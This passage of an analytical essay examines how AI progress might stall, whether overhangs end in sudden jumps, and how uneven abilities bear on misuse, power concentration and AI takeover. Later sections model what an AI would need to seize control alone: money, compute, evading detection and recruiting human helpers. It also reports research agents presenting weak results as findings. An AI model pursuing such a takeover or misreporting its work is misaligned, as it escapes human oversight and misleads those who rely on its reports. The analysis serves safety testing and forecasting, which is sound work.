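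Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects instead that a model will use more compute on a ten-hour task than on a one-hour task, just as a person would charge more for the longer task. So rising bills are a sign of the problem Ord describes only if the AI's cost also rises as a share of what a person would cost. Redwood Research finds that this share has not risen as models have improved, so most recent progress probably didn't come from paying more for each task. But this also means that developers have not yet used up much of the gain available from paying more.

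### Which stalls it gets around

Spending more compute on each answer is most useful when training text runs out, because a model can reason for longer about what it already knows. Longer reasoning can't supply facts that nobody wrote down, so it would help more with mathematics and programming than with the rare practical knowledge that a text shortage affects first.

A shortage of chips or power limits inference as well as training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand, by rough measures, has been growing tenfold a year. According to a newer figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year. Even at that rate, a hundredfold increase in compute per answer would take three years if the number of answers stayed the same. Power would be a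 little easier to find than for training, since a company can spread inference over many smaller sites. Long agentic tasks also need a lot of fast memory, which is already scarce.

A company can avoid most of this problem by spending the extra compute on only a few questions. Giving one question in 10,000 a hundred times the usual compute raises the total by only about 1%. In a compute wall, the best available answers could therefore keep improving for the developer's own researchers, a government or a few rich customers, while ordinary users noticed no change.

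In an investment bust, chips would be cheap, but someone would still have to pay for each answer. A drug company or an intelligence agency might pay $10,000 for an important solution, while most chatbot users would not pay $10. Spending more compute on each answer would therefore continue mainly in work where one right answer is worth a lot, which unfortunately includes finding flaws in software.

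Spending more compute on inference helps less when the stall comes from diminishing returns. If only pretraining has stopped producing gains, inference can add the equivalent of a few more years of progress. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. If reinforcement learning also stops producing gains, models will stop benefiting from more thinking at roughly the same point as they do now. Epoch AI also finds that developers can trade training for inference only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. A developer who could no longer extend that range would eventually exhaust it.

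## Which stalls build up unused capacity and end abruptly

A stall that ends in a jump can leave the world worse off than no stall, because years of progress then arrive within months. A jump requires unused capacity, which would usually be chips that companies kept buying while they waited for a better way to use them.

### Three kinds of overhang

An overhang is a stock of one input that builds up while another is missing, and that developers can use at once when the missing one arrives. People also use the word more loosely. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that when its author asked friends for a definition, the most common answer was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. That is little use for forecasting, because with good enough methods even very little hardware might do. The post suggests asking how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training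 runs. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) measures this in orders of magnitude, which gives

overhang = log₁₀(compute available for one run within months ÷ compute of the largest run so far).

A developer that could suddenly do a run 100 times larger than any before has an overhang of 2. Compute is only one of the things that can build up:

- Hardware waiting for algorithms: the number of chips grows while developers lack a method that makes good use of them.
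- Algorithms waiting for hardware: researchers find methods that would work well at large scale, but they don't have the chips to use them there.
- Abilities not yet drawn out: a finished model could do more if someone found the right prompts, tools or further training.

A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on compute might itself create a stock of unused algorithms. Researchers who expect twice as much compute next year look for ways to use it. If they expected no increase for years, they would look for more fundamental efficiency gains, some of which might also work at a larger scale. Stein-Perlman doubts this because companies already have good reasons to look for such methods, but he is not confident. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support both views, because the results suggest that the most valuable methods are also the hardest to recognise without large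 clusters.

Drawing out a finished model's abilities takes no new chips or large training run. Using only 1,000 worked examples, researchers have brought ordinary models close to the level of some early reasoning models. So a stall could appear to end suddenly in models that people had already downloaded, and nobody could recall those copies.

### Early versions of the idea

The idea is older than today's language models. By 2010 several well-known researchers had argued that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI by 2060, because computers would soon outperform the human brain and the software would follow within about two decades. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would happen if software was the limit. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) gives their conclusion that an early breakthrough would probably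 lead to slower and more predictable change than a late one, which would have far more hardware available.

The programmer Jaan Tallinn made the same point a year later, in a statement quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011). He expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom, describes how people could then copy the software onto all the cheap computers available, and AI systems would soon outnumber humans.

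Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* added the idea of a content overhang, the store of human writing that a machine could absorb quickly once it could read well. A member of the online reading group *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* objected that the hardware and content overhangs were both one-off gains that researchers had probably used up already. The objection now looks right for text, because developers have trained on much of what is public. It was premature for hardware, since AI then used only a small part of the world's computing power and developers have been expanding into the rest ever since. Later models of AI progress, such as Tom Davidson's compute-centred model of 2023, therefore also include how fast developers can raise their spending and take chips from other uses.

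### The argument for a jump

For a stall to end in a jump, three things have to be true:

1. Another input keeps growing during the stall.
2. Developers can move that input to frontier training at once.
3. The missing input arrives suddenly.

The input growth assumed in the first premise is hard to sustain if AI developers are the input's main customers. Jeffrey Heninger (2023) makes this point in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. Record-breaking cars use almost none of the world's jet engines, so jet engines improve whether or not anyone builds such cars. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips. If AI stopped improving and investors lost interest, chipmakers would sell less and spend less on research. The premise holds best when the stall is a data wall, because companies could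 keep making money from existing models and would need more chips to serve their customers.

Those chips would be busy. A company that already uses a third of its chips for training can at most triple that share, which would leave no chips for customers. It also can't jump straight to the largest run its chips allow. Stein-Perlman notes that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Engineers learn from each increase in scale which settings fail and which hardware faults to expect.

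A new method can arrive suddenly, but the first version is often weak. The transformer appeared in 2017, and OpenAI took until 2020 to scale it to GPT-3. Reasoning models spread much faster, partly because developers could apply the training to models they already had. The reading-group member also considered whether the right algorithm might not work at all until it was complete, and then work very well. In that case the algorithm would cause the sudden change, and the amount of hardware would affect only how capable the new system could become.

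### A five-year wait for a new method

Suppose progress stops for five years until someone finds a better way to train models. The size of the overhang then depends on how fast training compute grows in the meantime. If budgets stay flat and chips get 1.4 times better value each year, compute grows

1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4-fold.

If the boom continues at 3.5-fold a year, it grows

3.5⁵ ≈ 525-fold.

A middle case is probably more realistic, with two more years of boom before investors lose patience. The last column shows the gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index if the new method restores the recent rate of about 13 points per tenfold increase in effective compute.

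| Growth in compute during the stall | Total growth | Overhang | Equivalent years of boom | Gain on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold a year | 5.4-fold | 0.7 | 1.3 | 9 points |
| 3.5-fold for two years, then 1.4-fold | 34-fold | 1.5 | 2.8 | 20 points |
| 3.5-fold a year | 525-fold | 2.7 | 5 | 35 points |

A 20-point gain is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The table excludes the new method's own contribution, which might be larger.

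Even the largest overhang would take time to use. A cautious developer might spread the 525-fold increase over three runs, each up to ten times larger than the last. If each run takes three and a half months and the engineers need two months between runs, this would take about 14 months, much less than five years. A less cautious developer could use two runs and finish in nine months, at a greater risk of wasting an expensive run.

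The 525-fold case requires investors to keep multiplying their spending for five years while the models hardly improve. At Nesov's estimate of what a frontier training system costs today, spending would pass a trillion dollars well before the five years are over. An overhang of 1 to 2 therefore seems more plausible than one of nearly 3, unless AI products become so profitable that companies need the chips anyway.

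### How each stall would end

| Stall | What builds up | What ends it | How progress probably resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage | Some chips without electricity, and methods that need larger runs | New power plants and grid connections | Gradually, with small jumps at single sites |
| Chip or memory shortage | Powered buildings, and methods that need larger runs | New factories, which take months to reach full output | Gradually |
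| Data wall | Compute that serves customers in the meantime | Methods that learn more from the same text | In a jump if one method does most of the work |
| Diminishing returns in every stage | Compute, for as long as investors keep paying | A new kind of model or training | Possibly in a large jump, at an unknown date |
| Investment bust | Ageing chips, finished sites, and methods nobody can afford to scale up | Investors' confidence returns | Quickly at first on rented chips, then only as fast as factories recover |
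| Legal cap on training runs | Compute and methods | The cap expires, or the government repeals or loosens it | In a jump if the cap ends suddenly and chipmaking has continued |

Worldwide, a power shortage eases gradually as plants come online one at a time, but a single company's compute can jump. If a company runs 2 GW of chips and has another 3 GW's worth in storage, a new 3 GW connection increases its compute 2.5-fold, equal to about nine months of growth at the boom rate. Companies have good reason to avoid storing chips, because a stored chip earns nothing and loses nearly 30% of its value annually if compute gets 1.4 times cheaper each year.

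An investment bust would leave the world with ageing chips and, after three years with spending down 80%, about 1.7 times today's compute, compared with 12 times if the boom had continued. Developers whose budgets recovered could rent existing machines from other users within weeks, so the largest training runs might grow quickly for a few months. After that, developers would need new chips from factories that had cancelled their expansion plans.

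The bust would also break up the teams that build data centres and train models. Heninger notes, in discussing regulatory bans, that money can return quickly when a field recovers, but people who have moved to other careers come back more slowly. Finished sites, grid connections and methods that researchers had worked out but couldn't afford to test at scale would all save time. They would make the recovery faster than the original boom in some respects, but would not produce anything close to a 525-fold jump.

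A data wall and broad diminishing returns are the stalls most likely to end abruptly, because chipmakers keep producing chips while developers wait for an idea. But if methods for training on less text improved in small steps, a data wall would fade gradually.

### Evidence from other technologies

Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies, meaning cases where something outside the technology stopped its progress, an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up with the old trend. He found no good example in several hundred graphs, taken from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies of unusually fast progress.

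The land speed record came closest to this pattern. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The first record by a jet-powered car began two years of very fast gains, which nearly returned the record to its old trend before progress stalled again. But hardly anyone had much money at stake in the record. If it had mattered more, someone would probably have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

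Heninger also describes technologies that stalled for technical reasons and then recovered quickly. Progress in optical fibre paused between the third and fourth generations because the next design needed three changes to work together, while most earlier advances had needed only one. Once engineers had all three, capacity rose fast enough to return to the old trend. Particle accelerators went through similar periods, in which one design approached its limits and a new one restarted progress.

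He sets these cases aside because he is interested in the effects of a ban. But they are the best precedents on his list for a stall caused by diminishing returns, and they show that a technology can make up for lost time when a new design arrives. They are weaker evidence for an overhang, because the catch-up seems to have come from the new designs and not from inputs that had built up during the stall.

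A reader suggested a military example in the comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. From 1922 a treaty limited the size of the great powers' navies, while aircraft kept improving. Heninger checked figures for total naval tonnage and found a possible overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. Some of the figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. The reader replied that only aircraft carriers mattered. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large carriers and one small one. By the reader's count, which treats a small carrier as 30% of a large one, its carrier strength had grown about eightfold by 1945. Another commenter answered that the country built so many carriers because it was at war, and would have built a lot of ships anyway.

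Heninger's search is moderately good evidence against assuming a jump after a pause. It found many pauses, and similar or slower growth followed most of them. But few of the technologies depended on a single input growing several-fold a year, as AI does on compute. In most industries, an input that improves by a few per cent a year wouldn't build up much of an overhang in five years, even if the theory were correct.

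### Would a deliberate pause create a jump?

People disagree most about overhangs when debating whether governments should pause AI development. Suppose a law bans all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lapses. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends developers can train much larger models than before. A reader who defended this view in the comments on Heninger's search expected other things to build up too, including chips designed for AI, realistic simulations for testing robots, and software for combining many small models. These would all become available to frontier developers at once.

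Some people conclude that faster progress now is safer. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists one such opinion its author had heard, that AI will advance more smoothly the faster people work on it. This had some basis in 2023. GPT-4's training compute had cost an estimated $40 million, so a company willing to spend $50 billion on one run could have spent 1,250 times as much as soon as it had the chips and a reason to do it. A frontier run now costs about $500 million, so the same company could spend only 100 times as much. By spending more each year, developers have used up much of the room for a sudden increase, but they also reached dangerous levels of capability sooner.

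Heninger answers that a real pause would differ from the one in the example because governments rarely end a ban completely on a fixed date. In 1974 American scientists stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a conference the next year replaced the halt with strict rules. Some of those rules have since loosened, but the field is still more tightly regulated than before the halt. A ban would also make AI look like a bad investment, so money and talented people would move elsewhere.

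Nuclear power is a case where nobody expects a full catch-up after a stall. Its construction costs were falling in the 1960s, before tighter safety rules reversed the trend. If the old trend had continued unseen and the industry could now catch up with it, costs would fall about a million-fold. Supporters say that looser rules might cut today's costs tenfold.

Stein-Perlman expects an outcome somewhere between developers catching up fully after a pause and resuming at the old rate, in which case a five-year pause would delay everything by five years. AI progress also leads to further progress, because better models bring in revenue and user data, attract researchers and speed up their work. A paused developer loses these benefits as well as the progress itself, which makes a full catch-up less likely.

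He adds that some policies don't create an overhang. A tax that makes compute more expensive leaves fewer unused chips, and rules that slow the spread of ideas don't build up a stock of chips. Even a cap on training runs can avoid a jump if it rises over time. A cap that rose 1.4-fold a year, for example, would allow the growth that a fixed budget could buy anyway. The danger comes from a cap that stays fixed for years and then disappears, perhaps because a court strikes it down or a rival country makes a breakthrough.

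A fixed cap of two or three years seems the most dangerous design, because it is long enough for a tenfold gap to open and short enough for investors to keep paying for chips in the hope that it will end. During a six-month pause, factories would keep delivering chips that companies had already ordered, so the first premise of the jump argument would hold, but compute would grow only 1.9-fold even at the boom rate. A ten-year pause would in principle allow a much larger overhang, but it would also give companies ten years to stop buying AI chips.

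### Why a fast ending is more dangerous

When compute grows 3.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 22 months. In the three-run example, a developer starts a run up to ten times larger every five and a half months. Safety researchers would have a quarter of the usual time to study each model before the next one arrived. A dangerous ability that normally appears in a weak form first might be absent in one model and strong in the next.

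Governments have even less room to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical in which the past century's events happen ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The paper also gives the example of American regulators, who held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

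A jump would also increase the advantage of whoever moves first. At the boom rate, a four-month lead means having 1.5 times as much compute. If a developer is using up an overhang by scaling up its training runs tenfold every five and a half months, the same lead means having about 5 times as much. When chips are plentiful and cheap, the first mover could even be a company or government that nobody had been watching.

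Many copies of the new model could then run at once. A reader of the AI Impacts post guessed that GPT-4 could run on about eight chips, so the 24,000 chips that trained it could have run about 3,000 copies. Tripling a model's size takes about nine times as much compute to train it but only three times as much to run it, so the number of copies its training cluster can run also triples.

The harm depends on when this happens. *How to think about slowing AI* points out that a temporary slowdown followed by partial catch-up delays powerful AI but shortens the critical period just before it arrives. Stein-Perlman thinks this period is the most valuable for safety work, because researchers can study models that closely resemble the dangerous ones. One extra year with strong models might help them more than five extra years with weak ones.

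Governments could anticipate most hardware overhangs by counting chips. Epoch AI estimates that a single frontier training run recently used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity. If capacity kept growing 2.3-fold a year and the largest run stayed the same size, its share would fall to 0.04% in five years. Governments couldn't anticipate other kinds of overhang this way, because nobody can count the abilities that existing models have but don't yet show, or the methods that researchers have thought of but can't test.

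## When some abilities stall and others keep improving

In an uneven stall, some abilities stop improving or slow sharply while others keep improving at close to their old pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already calls AI's abilities "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. An uneven stall would widen those gaps.

An average score can hide this. Suppose a system scores 50 on each of four skills, and then improves in one of two ways:

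| Skill | Start | Even progress | Uneven progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attack code | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Laboratory advice | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Planning over months | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Judging what is worth doing | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| **Average** | 50 | 60 | 60 |

The average rises to 60 whether all four skills improve evenly or only attack coding improves. But if only attack coding improves, a criminal who needs nothing else gets a far better tool than even progress would provide, while an AI that needs all four skills to act alone still has three weak ones.

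Averages also mislead ordinary users. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a very good system can still be hard to use productively if its users can't tell where it will fail. An attacker has the same problem unless the results are easy to check.

### The profile each kind of stall would leave

If AI developers hit a data wall, skills that a program can check would improve more than broad knowledge. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog expects developers to rush into profitable areas with quick feedback, such as software engineering. Models would then become more specialised, with much wider gaps between their abilities.

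If developers rely on inference compute instead, progress depends on what an answer is worth. A customer gains from paying for longer reasoning when

extra cost < value of success × increase in success rate.

If longer reasoning costs an extra $60 per task and raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, it adds $30 in expected value to a task worth $100, so the customer should refuse it. For a software flaw worth $10,000, it adds $3,000 and is worth paying for. Progress would therefore continue on high-value tasks and stop on low-value ones, even where the low-value tasks are no harder.

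A compute wall or an investment bust would slow most skills together, because it would leave less compute for training, experiments and inference. Programming would still improve somewhat faster than other skills, since companies short of chips or money protect the products that sell. Diminishing returns in pretraining alone would produce much the same pattern of uneven progress as a data wall, while diminishing returns at every stage would make progress more even across skills.

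These profiles assume that practice at one skill does little for the others. Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic claims its Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier models at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never trained to do. If gains often spread like that, the gaps between skills would be smaller. Ease of checking is also an imperfect guide to what AI does well. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and only 25% in writing the code that runs its finished models. A program can test much of that code, so something else must make the work hard, perhaps having to fit changes into a large existing system.

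### The reliability gap

METR's time horizons shrink a great deal when the required success rate goes up:

| Model | 50% success | 80% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older task set) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5.2 |

METR (2026) later raised the 50% figure for Opus 4.5 by 11% on a newer set of tasks. The ratio may have narrowed between the two models, but this is uncertain because the 16-hour figure is only a lower bound.

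In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate has nothing to do with reliable performance, and wants to see results at 95% or 99%. METR's method allows a rough estimate because it fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. Going from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds (from 1:1 to 4:1) and divides Mythos Preview's time horizon by about 5.2. Quadrupling the odds again, to a success rate of 94%, would divide the horizon by 5.2 again, to 36 minutes. At 98%, it would be about 7 minutes.

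The last figure is especially doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length again. The increase from 27 minutes to over 3 hours at 80% success is almost entirely in that upper range, so it is probably a real advance, although the two models did not face the same tasks.

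METR's estimates are also noisy. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The tasks are also easier than real work in several ways, which Witkin takes from METR's own list in *Against the METR graph*. A program can score every task, none involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, so their 50% horizon in daily work is probably no more than a few hours.

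### Long office jobs and open-ended research

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests whether agents can finish ordinary computer work. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and a new email partway through changes what it has to do. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and an agent must pass all of them to complete it.

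Claude Opus 4.8 passed 54.8% of the checkpoints on average but completed only 20.6% of the tasks, so it passed an average of about 43% of the checkpoints in the tasks it failed. Completion fell to nearly zero on the longest tasks. Agents handled individual clicks and commands well, but they forgot constraints, missed new information and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

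Newer scores are much higher. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists two results for Claude Opus 5 at the same setting, 44% and 31% of tasks completed, without explaining the difference. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 42%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. Steel.dev also warns that the benchmark's June and August versions differ, so it is hard to tell how fast agents are improving. Even 31% would be a large gain in a few months, though more than two-thirds of the tasks would remain unfinished.

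Open-ended research is a different weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credits for experiments. It did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the agent's results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

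Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get reviews from other AI systems, which spotted many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

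METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that need this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But judgement is improving. In a year, the best models' test designs went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

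### Which threats need which abilities

Someone who misuses AI may need only one strong skill from it. The person supplies the goal, the patience and the money, and can step in when the system gets stuck. Weaknesses such as losing track of a project after two days would make an AI a poor substitute for an employee, but they may hardly matter to an attacker who only wants it to find a software vulnerability.

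An AI that tried to take control without human help would need many skills together. It would have to get hold of computers and money, avoid detection, adapt its plans for months, deal with people and keep its hardware running. Suppose there are five such skills, all of them necessary, and that the system would succeed at four of them with 95% probability and at the fifth with 10%. Its chance of succeeding at everything is

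0.95⁴ × 0.10 ≈ 8%.

Perfecting the four strong skills would raise this only to 10%. According to this weak-link argument, progress in other skills adds little danger of a takeover as long as one necessary skill stays poor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that access can also be a weak link, because a better model does not automatically get wider permissions or more influence in the world.

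Concentration of power depends more on cheap, reliable labour than on originality. A ruler or company usually needs the cooperation of many officials, guards and clerks, and some of them may refuse an illegal order. AI that did their ordinary work dependably would remove that check, even if it could not produce original ideas.

Agents are not yet that kind of labour. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks at about $25.50 per attempt, or $196 per completed task. Simular, a company that helped create the benchmark, reports that its agent completed 28% at $15.70 per attempt, or $56 per completed task. At $30 an hour, a person would cost about $48 for the median task and would usually finish it. The agents' costs also leave out the work of finding which tasks they got wrong. But if costs and failure rates keep falling, agents will soon be cheaper than people for some of this work.

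### Two imagined systems

Two hypothetical systems illustrate extreme versions of the two profiles. The first writes attack code as well as the best human experts, but in every hour of work it has a 2% chance of making a mistake that ruins the project. It has a 45% chance of getting through a 40-hour week without such a mistake, and a less than 1% chance of getting through a six-week project (240 hours). The second is no better than an average office worker at anything, but its chance of a ruinous mistake is only 0.05% an hour, so it finishes the six-week project 89% of the time.

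| Threat | Expert in code, unreliable over weeks | Ordinary but reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | High: a person can direct short attacks and discard failures | Lower: mainly fraud and other crimes that need many hands |
| Takeover by an AI acting alone | Low, unless something makes up for its unreliability | Low while experts guard the systems it would need |
| Concentration of power | Moderate: useful for spying, but people must still supervise it | High: could replace staff whose refusal would matter |

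A data wall or heavy reliance on training on tasks with checkable answers would push AI towards the first system. The second system is harder to link to a stall. It might emerge if companies could no longer make their best models much more capable and focused on making them dependable.

The ordinary system and the expert one would be more dangerous together than either would be alone. The ordinary system could run the project and use the expert one for the few hours of difficult programming. A stall that left each developer with only one kind of system would give limited protection if anyone could rent both.

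### Can other strengths cover the weak link?

Many copies could try the same thing. If 1,000 copies of the code expert each attempted the six-week project, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would almost certainly finish. But failed attempts in the real world can attract attention. Suppose the copies try one after another, each succeeds with probability p, defenders notice a failed attempt with probability d, and the first one they notice ends the whole effort. The chance of success is then

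p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × d].

If each attempt has a 0.78% chance of success, an attacker has a 44% chance of succeeding before being noticed when defenders notice one failure in 100, and a 7% chance when they notice one in ten. Nobody sees the failures of an attacker who practises on a private copy of some software. Retries therefore help much more with finding flaws than with taking over institutions. They don't help when an ability is missing altogether, just as further attempts never solved most of the Erdős problems.

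Checking the work in small pieces helps more. If the 240 hours are divided into one-hour pieces, with a perfect check on each and three tries at any piece that fails, the code expert completes the project 99.8% of the time instead of under 1%. If the check misses half of the mistakes, the completion rate is about 9%. Poor reliability is therefore a weak barrier where good checks exist, which is worrying for long cyberattacks. It is a much stronger barrier for tasks that lack good checks, such as judging a research plan or whether a person is about to report something.

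Genewein and colleagues suggest that groups of specialised agents could overcome the limits of any single system, such as how much it can keep in memory. They leave open how much copies of one model gain from working together, beyond doing more things at once. The rejected research papers are a discouraging example because AI reviewers found real faults in the agents' work, but the agents still couldn't use the criticism to produce good papers.

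People could fill other gaps in an AI's abilities. An AI with money could hire someone to sign a lease or install a server without explaining why, and AI is already persuasive enough to recruit helpers. But each helper might become suspicious and talk. If a helper understands and supports the plan, the threat is more like misuse, where the AI needs fewer skills of its own.

An AI that programs well might eventually improve its weak skill by building better memory and checking tools or by speeding up AI research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly with the help of its own AI. But Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this applies to tasks that are easy to measure, so it doesn't show that judgement is catching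 up.

The weak-link argument is therefore reasonably good when the system's weakness is judgement, but poor when the weakness is unreliability in work that a program can check. It also doesn't cover misuse or concentration of power, where people can supply whatever the system lacks.

### The view that the gaps are hard limits

Some researchers think more of the same training won't produce the missing abilities. Marcus considers reliability the central problem of generative AI, and a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't persuade him otherwise. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods, in which a model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, are not enough for human-level AI. One missing ability is continual learning, which means learning from experience without losing older skills. A person who spends six weeks on a project understands it far better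 at the end, whereas a fixed model has to rely on notes. Judgement may be even harder to develop, because developers can't train it quickly without a reliable way to score it.

If this is right, an uneven stall could last for decades, and an AI acting alone might remain unable to take over even as its programming became superhuman. Recent results don't rule that out, but they are evidence against fixed limits. Agents improved substantially on long office tasks within months, and models' test designs got better within a year. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from tools around the model, such as programs that run and verify code. That supports his doubts about scaling, but it also means engineers can repair some weaknesses without a better model. Genewein and colleagues treat continual learning as an active area of research that could extend current methods.

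Judgement is the strongest candidate for a lasting limit on AI, but the only evidence is two rejected papers and a handful of new tests. It would be unwise to plan more than a few years ahead on the assumption that this limit will hold.

### Warning signs and safety tests

Uneven progress leads people who judge AI by everyday use to think it is safer than it is. Someone who watches an agent fail to file an expense claim may find it hard to believe that the same model can break into a company's network. Policymakers could make the same mistake with a whole generation of models, especially if the abilities that stall are the ones most voters use.

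Uneven progress can also remove the gradual build-up that people expect before a serious danger. In the example with five skills, suppose the weak one improves from 10% to 90%. The average score rises only from 78% to 94%, but the chance of succeeding at all five rises from 8% to 73%. A missing ability, such as continual learning, could have this effect if it arrived after the others were strong.

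The two imagined systems would differ in how much warning they gave. The unreliable code expert would probably leave many clumsy failures for investigators to study. The ordinary, reliable system might raise no alarm, because a government that used it to replace clerks and guards one department at a time would appear to be saving money.

Safety tests should measure the abilities each threat depends on, not average ability. For misuse, testers should look at the model's strongest dangerous skill, with a person helping and many attempts allowed. For takeover, they should test each necessary skill separately and see whether tools, copies or hired people can make up for the weakest. For concentration of power, they should measure how much a finished job costs and how often someone has to step in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that safeguards developed for one configuration may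 need revision when the configuration changes. If a model was safe because it forgot its plans, testers should therefore run new tests as soon as someone gives it a better memory.

Testers know least about the skills the weak-link argument depends on. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A developer could therefore have precise figures for how fast its model's programming is improving, but only a few experts' opinions on whether the model's judgement is still poor enough to prevent a takeover.
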